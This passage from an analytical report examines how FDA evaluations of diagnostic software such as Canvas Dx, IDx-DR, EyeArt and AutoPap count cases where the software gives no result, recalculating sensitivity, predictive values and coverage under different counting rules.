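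### Canvas Dx

Canvas Dx, made by Cognoa, is for children between 18 months and six years old whose parents or doctors are worried about their development. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, which trained analysts score. The child's doctor answers another questionnaire. The algorithm combines these inputs into a score between 1 and 6. It reports "Positive for ASD" (autism spectrum disorder) above an upper threshold, "Negative for ASD" below a lower one, and otherwise "No Result". The FDA authorized Canvas Dx only for use alongside the child's history and the doctor's observations.

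According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, the positive predictive value had to exceed 65% and the negative predictive value 85%. The primary objective also included measuring the share of children who got no result, but it set no limit on that share, so the study could not fail on it. Sensitivity and specificity were secondary measures with no minimum.

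The study enrolled 711 children at 14 sites. The inputs were incomplete for 126 of them, and another 160 never had the specialist evaluation. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022), the published account of the study, estimates that COVID-19 prevented about 100 of those evaluations. A specialist diagnosed each of the remaining 425 children, a second specialist reviewed the case, and a third settled any disagreement.

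| Canvas Dx result | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| No Result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The software gave 135 children (32%) an answer and was right about 119 of them. The positive predictive value was 80.8% and the negative predictive value 98.2%, both far above the goals.

Coverage would be even lower if it counted the children whose families never finished the inputs. If all 585 children with complete inputs had received answers at the same rate, about 186 of the 711 enrolled (26%) would have had one. But some families may have dropped out for reasons that apply only in a study, so coverage might be higher in a clinic.

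### Recounting the autism study

Here are the four ways of counting from the previous section, applied to Canvas Dx.

| Treatment of "No Result" | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 98.4% (63/64) | 78.9% (56/71) | 80.8% (63/78) | 98.2% (56/57) |
| Count it as positive | 99.2% (121/122) | 18.5% (56/303) | 32.9% (121/368) | 98.2% (56/57) |
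| Count it as negative | 51.6% (63/122) | 95.0% (288/303) | 80.8% (63/78) | 83.0% (288/347) |
| Count it as an error | 51.6% (63/122) | 18.5% (56/303) | 20.3% (63/310) | 48.7% (56/115) |

The FDA's 2007 guidance suggested reporting the two middle rows. Canvas Dx would have missed one of its goals under each of them. The positive predictive value is about half of the required 65% if "No Result" counts as positive, and the negative predictive value is two percentage points below the required 85% if it counts as negative. As with Apple, the goals did not apply to these counts, and a regulator using these counts would presumably have set different goals.

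The two rows are too far apart to show much about how well the algorithm can tell autistic children from others. Sensitivity could be anywhere from 51.6% to 99.2%, and specificity from 18.5% to 95.0%.

The software gave an answer for 52.5% of autistic children (64 of 122) and 23.4% of the other children (71 of 303). Multiplying each figure by the accuracy on that group's answered cases gives the share of all children in the group who were classified correctly, which was 51.6% for autistic children and 18.5% for the others.

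Megerian and colleagues publish those two all-case figures but misinterpret them. They write that sensitivity and specificity would fall to these levels if the software could not decline, and they take the drop as evidence that declining is an important safeguard. But the software would then have to call each of the 290 children positive or negative, and it would get some of them right. If it called them all positive, for example, it would find 121 of the 122 autistic children. The published figures would hold only if it got all 290 wrong. Software with a sensitivity of 51.6% and a specificity of 18.5% would do worse than tossing a coin. The study did not report what the algorithm would have said about those 290 children, so it can't show how many errors declining prevented, though declining may well be a valuable safeguard.

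The overall figures also don't show how seldom the software answered the hardest question, whether a child has autism or a different condition. Of the 303 children without autism, 263 had another developmental or behavioral condition. The software answered for 57 of these (22%), correctly calling 42 negative and wrongly calling 15 positive. Those 15 were its only false positives. It answered for 14 of the 40 children with no such condition (35%), all correctly.

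Megerian and colleagues attribute the large number of children without an answer to complex cases, noting that 91% of these children had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder. But 90% of the children who got an answer (121 of 135) had one too. The rates for particular conditions are more convincing evidence, as the software gave no result for 75% of the children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 82% of those with a phonological disorder, which affects speech sounds.

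Autistic children for whom the software gave no result were not clearly harder for specialists to diagnose. The diagnosing specialist was "completely certain" of the diagnosis in 64% of them, compared with 71% of the autistic children with a positive result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the children without a result may have been hard for the software to assess but not for a specialist.

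### Why predictive values hold only for the answered group

Apple's protocol had to exclude people from the sensitivity calculation. Cognoa's goals required no such exclusion because they were predictive values, which are calculated only from children who received a result. One advantage of predictive values is that they describe a situation parents actually face. If a child from a population like the study's receives a negative result, the chance that the child is autistic is about 2%.

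The accuracy figures for answered cases don't apply to the other 290 families, whose children got "No Result". One in five of those children was autistic, so a parent who reads that the software is "98% accurate when negative" would be badly mistaken to take "No Result" as mild reassurance.

The positive predictive value is also high partly because of which children got an answer. Autistic children made up 28.7% of the study but 47.4% of the answered group, since the software declined so many of the others. If it had answered for all 425 children with the same 98.4% sensitivity and 78.9% specificity, it would have produced about 120 true positives and 64 false positives, a positive predictive value of 65.2%, barely above the goal. It would probably have been less accurate on the extra children and missed the goal.

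Predictive values also change with the population. If a clinic used the software on 1,000 children, 100 of them autistic, and the software answered and erred at the same rates as in the study, it would give about 52 true positives and 45 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 54%, below the goal. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorized products in psychiatry, lists this dependence on prevalence as a limitation of Canvas Dx. The rates might not stay the same, however. Megerian and colleagues expect the software to decline fewer cases and have higher specificity in a group with more typically developing children.

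*Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output* (2019), by the FDA statistician Biswas, proposed a fuller way to report such results before the agency authorized Canvas Dx. Like the 2007 guidance, it warns against discarding the middle results, but it also advises against relying on worst-case or best-case figures. It recommends giving every result its own row, showing the share of people who get that result, their risk of having the condition, and the likelihood ratio. This is what the format gives for Canvas Dx.

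| Result | Share of all children | Share of these who are autistic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18.4% | 80.8% | 10.4 |
| No Result | 68.2% | 20.0% | 0.62 |
| Negative | 13.4% | 1.8% | 0.04 |

The fairest summary of the study seems to be that the positive and negative results carry a lot of information, while "No Result" carries a little, lowering the chance of autism from 29% to 20%. A doctor can also use "No Result" to decide what to do. That group had four children without autism for every autistic child, so evaluating all of them is worthwhile if the benefit of finding one autistic child outweighs the burden of evaluating four others. This follows from the decision rule in Biswas's paper, which weighs the benefit of treating someone who has the condition against the risk of treating someone who does not.

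### Cut-offs tuned to the goals

Cognoa agreed on the two goals with the FDA before choosing its cut-offs. Megerian and colleagues report that the developers treated 65% and 85% as minimums and tried different settings on their training and testing data, letting the share of unanswered cases vary. The developers then chose cut-offs that kept both predictive values above those minimums.

Biswas says that developers must fix such cut-offs before the clinical study, and the process Megerian and colleagues describe is consistent with that, so it was not cheating. The process also resembles the familiar approach of fixing a tolerable error and then maximizing coverage, but the goals limited only the error, so the developers could decide how hard to work on coverage.

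Goals like these permit very low coverage. Even if the FDA had required the lower confidence limits, and not just the estimates, to clear 65% and 85%, nine positive and 23 negative results would have been enough by the study's method of calculating those limits, provided all 32 were right. The software could have returned "No Result" for the other 393 children and passed while identifying nine of the 122 autistic children. A company with less accurate software could enroll more children until it had enough confident answers.

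In the real study, the positive predictive value exceeded its goal by almost 16 points and the negative predictive value by 13. With the same 63 true positives, the software could have given 33 false positives instead of 15 and still had a positive predictive value above 65%. It might therefore have passed with looser cut-offs too. However, the margins were smaller at the lower confidence limits (70.3% and 90.6%), and Cognoa could not have known the results in advance.

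Later developments also suggest that the technology can answer more than 32% of cases. According to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, adjusting the thresholds in 2023 let Canvas Dx answer more often without changing its accuracy. The FDA (2025) cleared a plan for further changes, which are expected to raise coverage with predictive values at least as good. *Digital Mental Health* reports that the software answered 63.0% of 254 cases in ordinary practice, with predictive values of 92.4% and 97.6%.

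### Why the FDA authorized Canvas Dx

The FDA emphasized how few wrong answers there were. One child had a false negative and fifteen had false positives. The FDA called the number of false positives "moderately low" and noted that these children might still benefit from treatment meant for autism. Every child in the study already had a possible developmental delay.

The FDA saw earlier diagnosis as the main benefit, because it gives autistic children earlier access to treatment. Jeff Shuren, who headed the agency's device center, made the same argument in the press release quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. For the children with no result, the FDA recommended additional standardized testing. It expected even the 58 autistic children among them to benefit, reasoning that "No Result" might prompt earlier testing and referrals.

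The study offers weak support for the claim about earlier diagnosis. The agency compared the average U.S. age at diagnosis, 4.3 years, with the 2.8 years it observed in the trial. But the trial enrolled only children under six, and the autistic children in it had a mean age of 2.96 years whether or not the software answered. The lower age mostly reflects who enrolled. Nobody compared how soon children got a diagnosis with and without Canvas Dx.

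The expected benefit of "No Result" is also doubtful. Megerian and colleagues cite research in which about 60% of children who failed an autism screening in primary care got neither a referral nor a diagnosis. If a failed screening so often leads to neither, a doctor might easily do nothing about an inconclusive result.

### Whether a partial answer deserves a pass

The case for these decisions is that a doctor can use a tool that rarely answers, provided its answers are reliable. Families may wait up to 18 months between a first screening and a specialist's diagnosis, and primary care doctors diagnose only about 1% of autistic children in the United States, according to Megerian and colleagues. If Canvas Dx lets a pediatrician settle a third of cases, only the other two thirds go on to a specialist, and the queue gets shorter. In The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises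 questions, concerns*, Sharief Taraman of Cognoa defended the product by saying that it lets pediatricians diagnose some children who would otherwise have to wait.

All-case accuracy would not show this benefit. Canvas Dx was right about 119 of 425 children, or 28%. A useless rule that called every child non-autistic would have been right about 303, or 71%. A regulator who insisted on a high all-case score would reject a tool that helps some patients or push its maker to guess about the rest.

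The argument holds only if patients who get no answer are no worse off than before, which isn't guaranteed. Taraman told The Transmitter that the process takes a few weeks, and a family may put off seeing a specialist in the meantime. Matthew Goodwin, an autism researcher at Northeastern University, objected that the app had missed many autistic children, whose care could be delayed if their parents did not seek further evaluation. Catherine Lord, who helped create a leading diagnostic assessment for autism, said the app "may cause more harm than help". Stephen Sheinkopf of Brown University thought it might serve as a second-level screening tool but was wary of using it as a formal diagnostic test. Only one autistic child got a wrong answer, so Goodwin's objection makes sense only if a missing answer can do some of the same harm as a wrong one, which the study did not measure.

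The objection to these decisions is more to the rule than to the two products. Apple's app answered 88% of the time and Canvas Dx 32%, but a product that answered 10% of the time could have met either set of goals. Commercial pressure provides some protection, because few clinics will pay for software that almost never answers. But buyers can't exert that pressure if they see only the answered-case figures, and a developer can raise those figures more easily by having the software answer less often than by building a better algorithm.

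The objection is much stronger for Canvas Dx. Most of Apple's unanswered recordings were unreadable, cardiologists struggled with many of the same traces, and the app's results across all cases were within about five points of the goals. Cognoa's developers adjusted the share of unanswered cases to meet the goals, and the software then gave no result for most of the children. A device's role as an adjunct can justify low coverage, but someone has to decide how low is acceptable. The FDA knew Canvas Dx's coverage and still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but it did not say what coverage would have been too low.

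Researchers still evaluate the software the same way. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) describes the use of Canvas Dx on 28 children, 19 of them autistic, at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. The software answered for 22 of them. The paper reports a sensitivity of 94.1% (16 of 17) and a specificity of 80% (4 of 5), leaving out the other six children because an abstention is not a classification. With all 28 children counted, the figures would be 84.2% (16 of 19) and 44.4% (4 of 9). The sample is small, and the specialists knew the software's result when they made their diagnoses. Resnik and colleagues do caution that the system's overall performance must be interpreted in light of how often it abstains.

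The decisions also matter for other companies. The FDA's order classifying the autism aid (2022) confirmed that later devices of the same type can use it as their predicate. The binding requirements for that type include evaluating sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, but set no minimum for coverage. A competitor whose product had better predictive values but gave an answer for only one child in five would still have to persuade reviewers that it was as safe and effective, but could point to a predicate whose goals gave no credit for answering more cases.

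## Requiring the system to answer often enough: eye screening

The performance goals for Canvas Dx limited how often it could be wrong, but not how often it could decline to answer. The FDA has paid more attention to how often software gives a result in screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Companies report this as "imageability", the share of patients with a valid reference grading for whom the device gives a disease result.

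Coverage matters more in eye screening because no doctor reads the photographs. A cardiologist can look at an inconclusive trace from an Apple Watch, and a pediatrician who gets "No Result" from Canvas Dx can still use the child's history. The staff of a primary care clinic usually can't interpret a retinal photograph, so a patient without an answer needs the specialist visit that the software is supposed to replace. Many don't make that visit. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

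### The IDx-DR study

The FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first product of this kind, through the De Novo route in April 2018. For the trial, the company, IDx, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic employees who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider images through dilated pupils, and three readers at a specialist center graded these by majority vote to set the reference standard. The software had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend seeing a specialist about treatment.

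Of the 900 people, 892 completed all the procedures and 819 entered the accuracy analysis. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The main analysis leaves out unanswered cases because it covers only people with valid results from both the software and the reading center. It is therefore not an intention-to-diagnose analysis, although Abràmoff and colleagues use a similar name, "intent-to-screen", for the design.

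The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), gives performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. These were the levels the designers hoped to see. The statistical test described by Abràmoff and colleagues was whether sensitivity exceeded 75% and specificity exceeded 77.5%. The lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 81.1%, so the study ruled out a true sensitivity of 75% but not one slightly below 85%.

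Imageability was 96.1% (819 of 852). The FDA listed this among the device's benefits, noting that the vast majority of participants got a result. But the FDA's summary gives no minimum for imageability, and the trial's methods section lists only sensitivity and specificity as primary outcomes.

The summary also gives two different counts of the people who got no answer. In one place, 33 people had no usable output and 40 had no reference grading. In another, the counts are 38 and 35. Both pairs add up to the 73 people missing from the analysis. The 96.1% comes from the first pair, but the confidence interval printed beside it (94.0% to 96.8%) fits the second, which would make imageability 95.6% (819 of 857). The difference is small, but it affects the number meant to measure coverage.

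### Retries, eye drops and the 80% target

Few devices would reach 96% on the first photograph. In the IDx-DR study, the operator took two pictures of each eye, and the software checked their quality within seconds. If they were inadequate, the operator could try twice more. If all three attempts failed, the operator gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and could try another three times. The final result was "insufficient quality" only if those attempts also failed.

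About 65% of participants completed the protocol on the first attempt, 12% needed one or two retries, and 24% needed eye drops. These shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they seem to include only people who eventually got an answer. If so, about 73% of everyone with a reference grading got an answer without eye drops, and another 23% got one after the drops and further attempts.

Retrying can help even when a patient is hard to image. In a separate repeatability study, operators ran the whole protocol ten times on each of 24 people. Five of the 240 image sets failed, all from one person, whose other five sets succeeded.

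The closest thing to a required level of coverage was a target for the operators. IDx's validation plan aimed to show that previously untrained people could capture four good images from at least 80% of the patients who completed the protocol. The trial reached 96%. Coverage in this sense depends on the camera, the training and the software together, which seems right, since a clinic buys all three. But 80% is a low minimum. If the device had answered for only 80% of the people with the disease, its sensitivity of 87.4% on answered cases means it would have found only 70% of them.

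### Three ways to count 38 people

Of the 38 people without an answer in the FDA's second count, ten had the disease. Under the device's labeling, clinics should immediately retest such patients or refer them to an eye care provider. Patients whose retest fails should therefore be referred to an eye care provider, as should patients with a positive result.

| Treatment of the 38 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
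|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.4% (173/198) | 89.5% (556/621) |
| Count them as sent home | 83.2% (173/208) | 90.0% (584/649) |
| Count them as referred | 88.0% (183/208) | 85.7% (556/649) |

If the clinic sends these patients home, the ten sick people count as missed and sensitivity drops below the 85% threshold. If it refers them, sensitivity is slightly higher than in the published analysis, and specificity falls but stays above 82.5%. The device passes or fails according to what the clinic does next, with no change to the software. (The formal test against 75% was easier. Even at 173 of 208, the lower confidence limit is about 77%, so the study would still have succeeded.)

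The referral count is the most realistic for a clinic that follows the labeling, provided the patients go to their referrals. It also includes the drawbacks of declining, since the clinic would refer 276 people instead of 238, and the share of those referred who have the disease would drop from 73% to 66%.

Counting by referral does credit the software with finding people whose disease it didn't detect. Software that declined every case would have a sensitivity of 100% under this rule, but its specificity would be zero. A regulator could therefore limit how often the software declines by setting a minimum specificity, without stating a separate coverage requirement. IDx-DR's specificity was 89.5% on the cases it answered, so it would have to answer at least 92% of healthy people to keep its overall specificity above 82.5%.

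The developers of EyeArt, a competing product, used the referral rule in a large early study. According to *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, the software could not screen 910 of 101,710 patient encounters. It gave "refer" as the result for all of them, and the researchers counted them as positive, which hardly affected the results because they made up under 1% of encounters.

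Whether IDx-DR meets the sensitivity threshold under the strict count depends on very few people. When the company reanalyzed the same study for a later version, it counted 31 people without an answer, five of whom had the disease. Counting those five as missed gives a sensitivity of 85.2% (173 of 203), which is just above the threshold, while counting ten as missed puts it below.

The FDA's summary also gives a "worst case" sensitivity of 80.7%, which a reader could easily mistake for the strict count. This figure accounts for people whose reference grading was missing, so nobody knew whether they had the disease. According to the summary, the calculation assumed that all 35 of them had it. Abràmoff and colleagues instead say that it gave each of 40 people the grading that contradicted the software's output. Either way, the figure reflects uncertainty about who had the disease and doesn't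 measure how often the software declined to answer.

### From a reported figure to an endpoint

Makers of later products used the 510(k) route with IDx-DR as the predicate, so they had to compare their products with a device that had a published imageability of 96%.

| Device | Answered without eye drops | Answered after the full protocol | Role of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (2018) | About 73% of patients | 96.1% of patients | Reported, no minimum |
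| EyeArt (2020) | 87.4% of eyes | 97.4% of eyes | Secondary outcome |
| AEYE-DS (2022) | About 88% of patients | 99.1% of patients | Reported, no minimum |
| IDx-DR v2.3 (2022) | 64.9% of patients, first attempt only | 95.2% of patients | Co-primary endpoint |

The EyeArt figures in the table come from *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2021), which covers 893 patients. The trial's primary analysis used undilated photographs, a harder test of coverage than the IDx-DR protocol. EyeArt grades each eye separately, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the others. A patient with one readable eye counts as half a success for EyeArt, while IDx-DR needs good images of both eyes.

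The FDA's summary for EyeArt, reproduced in Innolitics' *EyeArt* (2020), covers 655 of the patients and gives much more detail about the unanswered cases. Its full results table includes the eyes that the software, the reading center or both could not grade. The summary also reports a "sensitivity considering ungradables" beside each ordinary sensitivity, which counts diseased eyes that the software could not grade as missed.

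In the largest group, the software gave an answer for 96.7% of eyes when screening for vision-threatening disease, and its sensitivity was 91.7% (22 of 24). But four more eyes with the disease got no answer. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity to 78.6% (22 of 28), while counting them as referred raises it to 92.9%. Only 28 eyes had the disease, so these estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the 78.6% runs from 59% to 96%. Still, the software answered a smaller share of eyes with the disease (86%) than of eyes overall.

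The same pattern appears, but is weaker, for more-than-mild disease. Across the four groups in the summary, EyeArt gave no answer for 5.3% of eyes with the disease (10 of 188) and 2.3% of eyes without it (25 of 1,093). In the IDx-DR study, the shares were almost equal, at 4.8% of people with the disease and 4.3% of people without it. A minimum for overall coverage would therefore protect patients with the disease better with IDx-DR than with EyeArt.

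Another weakness of imageability is that it leaves out anyone the reading center could not grade, and those are often the patients whose eyes are hardest to photograph. EyeArt's table makes it possible to add them back. EyeArt gave no result for nine of the 29 eyes that the reading center couldn't grade for more-than-mild disease, compared with under 3% of the others. Including those 29 eyes lowers coverage only from 97.3% to 96.6%, because there were so few of them.

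AEYE-DS reported the highest coverage, with an imageability of 99.1%. Its operators could submit images up to six times, and about 88% of patients needed no eye drops. The FDA's summary, also hosted by Innolitics, lists goals for the lower confidence limits of sensitivity (above 82%) and specificity (above 87%), but none for imageability. The study enrolled 531 people and analyzed 462, so the accuracy figures leave out 13% of participants, which a buyer would not guess from the imageability figure. An imageability of 99.1% implies that only about four people went without an answer, so most of the other 65 must be missing for different reasons.

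Coverage became a co-primary endpoint with IDx-DR v2.3. This version had a new image quality classifier, which decides whether the system declines to answer. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), lists coverage as "diagnosability", the share of evaluated participants who get a diagnostic result, alongside sensitivity and specificity. The company ran the new software on the photographs from the original study.

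| Measure | Original version | v2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered on the first attempt | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| Answered on the final attempt | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Sensitivity, answered cases | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Specificity, answered cases | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Sensitivity, no answer counted as wrong | 85.2% (173/203) | 84.2% (171/203) |
| Specificity, no answer counted as wrong | 85.9% | 85.5% |

The new version, v2.3, answered ten fewer people on the final attempt. Its accuracy on answered cases rose slightly, but it found two fewer sick people. These changes are all small enough to be due to chance, and reusing old photographs probably put v2.3 at a disadvantage. In the original study, operators stopped taking pictures once the old classifier accepted them. If the new classifier had rejected those pictures at the time, the operators would have known to try again.

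If reviewers had seen only the figures for answered cases, v2.3 would have looked like a small improvement in every respect. The coverage endpoint and the worst-case table showed them that the improvement came with lower coverage. The FDA cleared the device, but neither the summary nor the special controls for retinal software give a published minimum for diagnosability. The only standard is equivalence with the predicate, so a regulator can judge a new product's coverage only by comparing it with an old one's.

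### Coverage in ordinary clinics

The lowest recent answer rate for IDx-DR comes from a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* that the software answered for 555 of 875 inpatients, or 63.4%. It rejected the images of 26.1%, and staff could not get any image from the remaining 10.5%.

That is 33 points below the trial, but the hospital used a different protocol. Staff gave no eye drops, because the drops can be risky for some patients when no ophthalmologist is present, and they could not retake images the software rejected. The right comparison is with the trial's first attempt, where IDx-DR answered for 62.7%. The populations differ, since half of the German patients had type 1 diabetes and some already had severe eye disease, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests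 that the retries and drops account for the trial's 96% more than the software does.

The chance of getting an answer varied with the patient's age, pupil size and disease severity, and with the operator's practice. Patients who got an answer were 46 years old on average, and those whose images the software rejected were 61. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got an answer. Staff got no usable set of pictures from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. The software rejected 47% of one medical student's patients on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months.

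Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, studied 1,716 patients at the same hospital over a longer period, so the two samples probably overlap. They compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, which scores every image it receives, even one it flags as poor quality. The reference standard was an ophthalmologist's examination with dilated pupils. The referral row below is calculated from their results.

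| Measure | IDx-DR | RetCAD |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an answer | 66.7% | 94.3% |
| Sensitivity, answered cases | 90.2% | 70.4% |
| Sensitivity, no answer counted as missed | 52.7% | 60.1% |
| Sensitivity, no answer counted as referred | 94.2% | About 75% |
| Patients referred, of 1,716 | 900 | 369 |

Which product looks better depends on how unanswered patients are counted. RetCAD finds more of the sick patients if the clinic sends unanswered patients home, and IDx-DR finds many more if the clinic refers them. But referring them leads to more specialist examinations. Of IDx-DR's 900 referrals, 571 were patients without an answer, and the hospital would avoid only 48% of specialist examinations, compared with 78% for RetCAD at its standard setting. Of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, IDx-DR gave a wrong answer to 18 and no answer to 130, so how the clinic handles those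 130 matters much more than any plausible improvement in accuracy on the rest.

Ungradable rates at other clinics fall between those in Karlsburg and those in the trials. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Clinical Practice*, a review of systems already in use, found rates from 3% to 24%. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports that, at 45 sites, the software could not grade 20.9% of patients' images for retinopathy, while human experts could not grade 13.1%. Because the software declined more often than the experts did on the same pictures, it has some room to improve. There was less room in Karlsburg, where IDx-DR rejected the pictures of 29% of the patients whom staff could photograph. Ophthalmologists could not read most of the rejected pictures either, and those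 they could read made up only about 5% of all the pictures available.

Exclusions can make coverage look better than it was. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy in Liberia* reports that 88.3% of participants had at least one gradable eye. But the researchers had removed 232 of the 1,589 participants because eye conditions prevented good photographs. Including them in the total would lower the share to between 75% and 79%.

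### Answering when the picture is unreadable

A developer can raise coverage by building better software, training operators or relaxing the quality check. Relaxing the check means the software answers on photographs that nobody could read reliably.

Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a program called RetinaLyze in ten Danish general practices. The program can report that an image's quality is insufficient, but it never did so, although two human quality checkers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. Sensitivity was 73.7% (14 of 19) on all images and 80.0% (12 of 15) without the ungradable ones. With so few cases of disease, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the program's 100% coverage did not mean that the images were good.

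*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found nearly the same thing at a public health center in India. The software graded 99.5% of 686 eyes, while human graders could not grade 50 of them, 21 of which had cataracts. The software flagged only about 8% of the eyes that the humans found ungradable. Its imageability would be higher than that of every device the FDA has cleared in this group. A regulator who sets a minimum coverage therefore also needs accuracy figures for the worst photographs the software accepts, checked against an examination that doesn't depend on those photographs.

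## Systems that clear the easy cases and pass the rest to a person

Pathology laboratories and radiology departments already have staff who read every case, unlike most clinics that use eye-screening software. Some software for these places clears only the cases it scores as clearly normal and leaves the rest to the staff. Declining a case is therefore routine, and the risk is that the software clears an abnormal case, which no person will look at.

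Every patient still gets a decision, from either the software or a person. Investigators can therefore compare the old and new workflows on the same patients, measuring the cancers found, the false alarms and the work involved.

### Pap smears in the 1990s

For a Pap smear, a technician searches a slide of cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or its precursors. AutoPap, a machine made by NeoPath, ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. The FDA approved it in 1995 for rechecking slides that technicians had already screened. NeoPath then asked permission to use it for the first screening, which meant nobody would look at some of the slides.

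In *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994), FDA expected most studies to compare a new device with the conventional method, in which people read the slides through a microscope. It asked companies to account for every patient they excluded. FDA considered patients' later health the best evidence of accuracy, but accepted readings by people who did not know the device's result as a substitute, partly because nobody can biopsy large numbers of women whose slides look normal.

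The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that an FDA advisory panel recommended against approval on NeoPath's first attempt, in September 1996, and called for more prospective studies comparing AutoPap with conventional review. The company returned with data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and in January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions.

*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology*, published in 1998, describes the kind of comparison the panel had wanted. Technicians first screened the slides in the usual way, and the laboratories rechecked a random 10%. AutoPap then ranked the same slides. The lowest-ranking quarter was archived as normal, and technicians screened the rest with access to each slide's score. The highest-ranking slides, about 15% of the total, were checked a second time. Where the two methods disagreed, the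 investigators determined which was right. The AutoPap method found more of the abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms.

FDA's May 1998 approval of AutoPap, an automated reader of cervical cytology slides, has the same structure. According to FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), the device identifies "up to 25%" of successfully processed slides as needing no further review and selects at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated high risk. The 25% limit is a maximum on coverage, whereas in eye screening a regulator would want a minimum. A maximum is reasonable here because each slide the device clears loses a human check. The 15% requirement makes the extra human review part of the device's intended use.

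The 25% figure covers only "successfully processed" slides. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, a study from 2000 and 2001, AutoPap could not process 977 of 9,665 specimens (10.1%), 12 of which were abnormal. At that failure rate, 25% of the processed slides is only 22.5% of all slides. Patients lose little as long as a technician reads the failures, but the laboratory saves less work than it would if the 25% applied to all slides.

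The AutoPap trial changed two things at once. The system archived a quarter of the slides unread, and it replaced a random recheck with one aimed at the most suspicious slides. The better-aimed recheck could have made AutoPap perform better overall even if the archive contained abnormal slides that a technician would have caught. The trial therefore supports the two changes together, but it is much weaker evidence on whether leaving slides unread was harmless.

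### Chest X-rays in Europe

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal. A radiologist reads the rest. ChestLink received European certification in 2022 in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes. The certificate, as quoted in Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device". In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health prefers to call this "partial autonomy", which seems more accurate for software that leaves most X-rays to people.

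Oxipit says ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, depending on the type of institution (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). As evidence on errors, the company has cited a preprint by researchers in Finland, who ran the software on 10,000 X-rays from primary care. Oxipit (2022) reports that the software had 99.8% sensitivity and 36.4% specificity, and missed no critical findings.

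An X-ray that ChestLink leaves to the radiologist counts as flagged, as under the referral rule in eye screening. The sensitivity therefore implies that the software wrongly cleared about two in every 1,000 abnormal X-rays, and the specificity is the share of healthy people's X-rays that it cleared.

At 36.4% specificity, ChestLink would clear only 36.4% of a department's X-rays even if all of them were normal. To reach 40%, the top of the company's range, it would need a looser cut-off or images that are easier to clear than the Finnish ones.

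The mix of patients also affects how many X-rays the software clears and how many of those are abnormal. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British test of ChestLink against 82,761 clinical reports, of which 37,048 (45%) were normal. If the Finnish error rates applied there, the software would clear about 16% of the X-rays, and roughly one in 150 of those would be abnormal. In a clinic where 90% of X-rays are normal, the same error rates would mean that it cleared 33%, and about one in 1,600 of those would be abnormal. These calculations only illustrate the effect of patient mix, since the error rates would probably differ too.

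Radiologists also miss abnormalities, so a wrongly cleared X-ray does extra harm only if the radiologist would have caught the problem. The software's error rate alone doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Leaving two thirds of mammograms unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, compared the two strategies directly. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, exams from 31,301 women each went through both. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the other, a program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's help.

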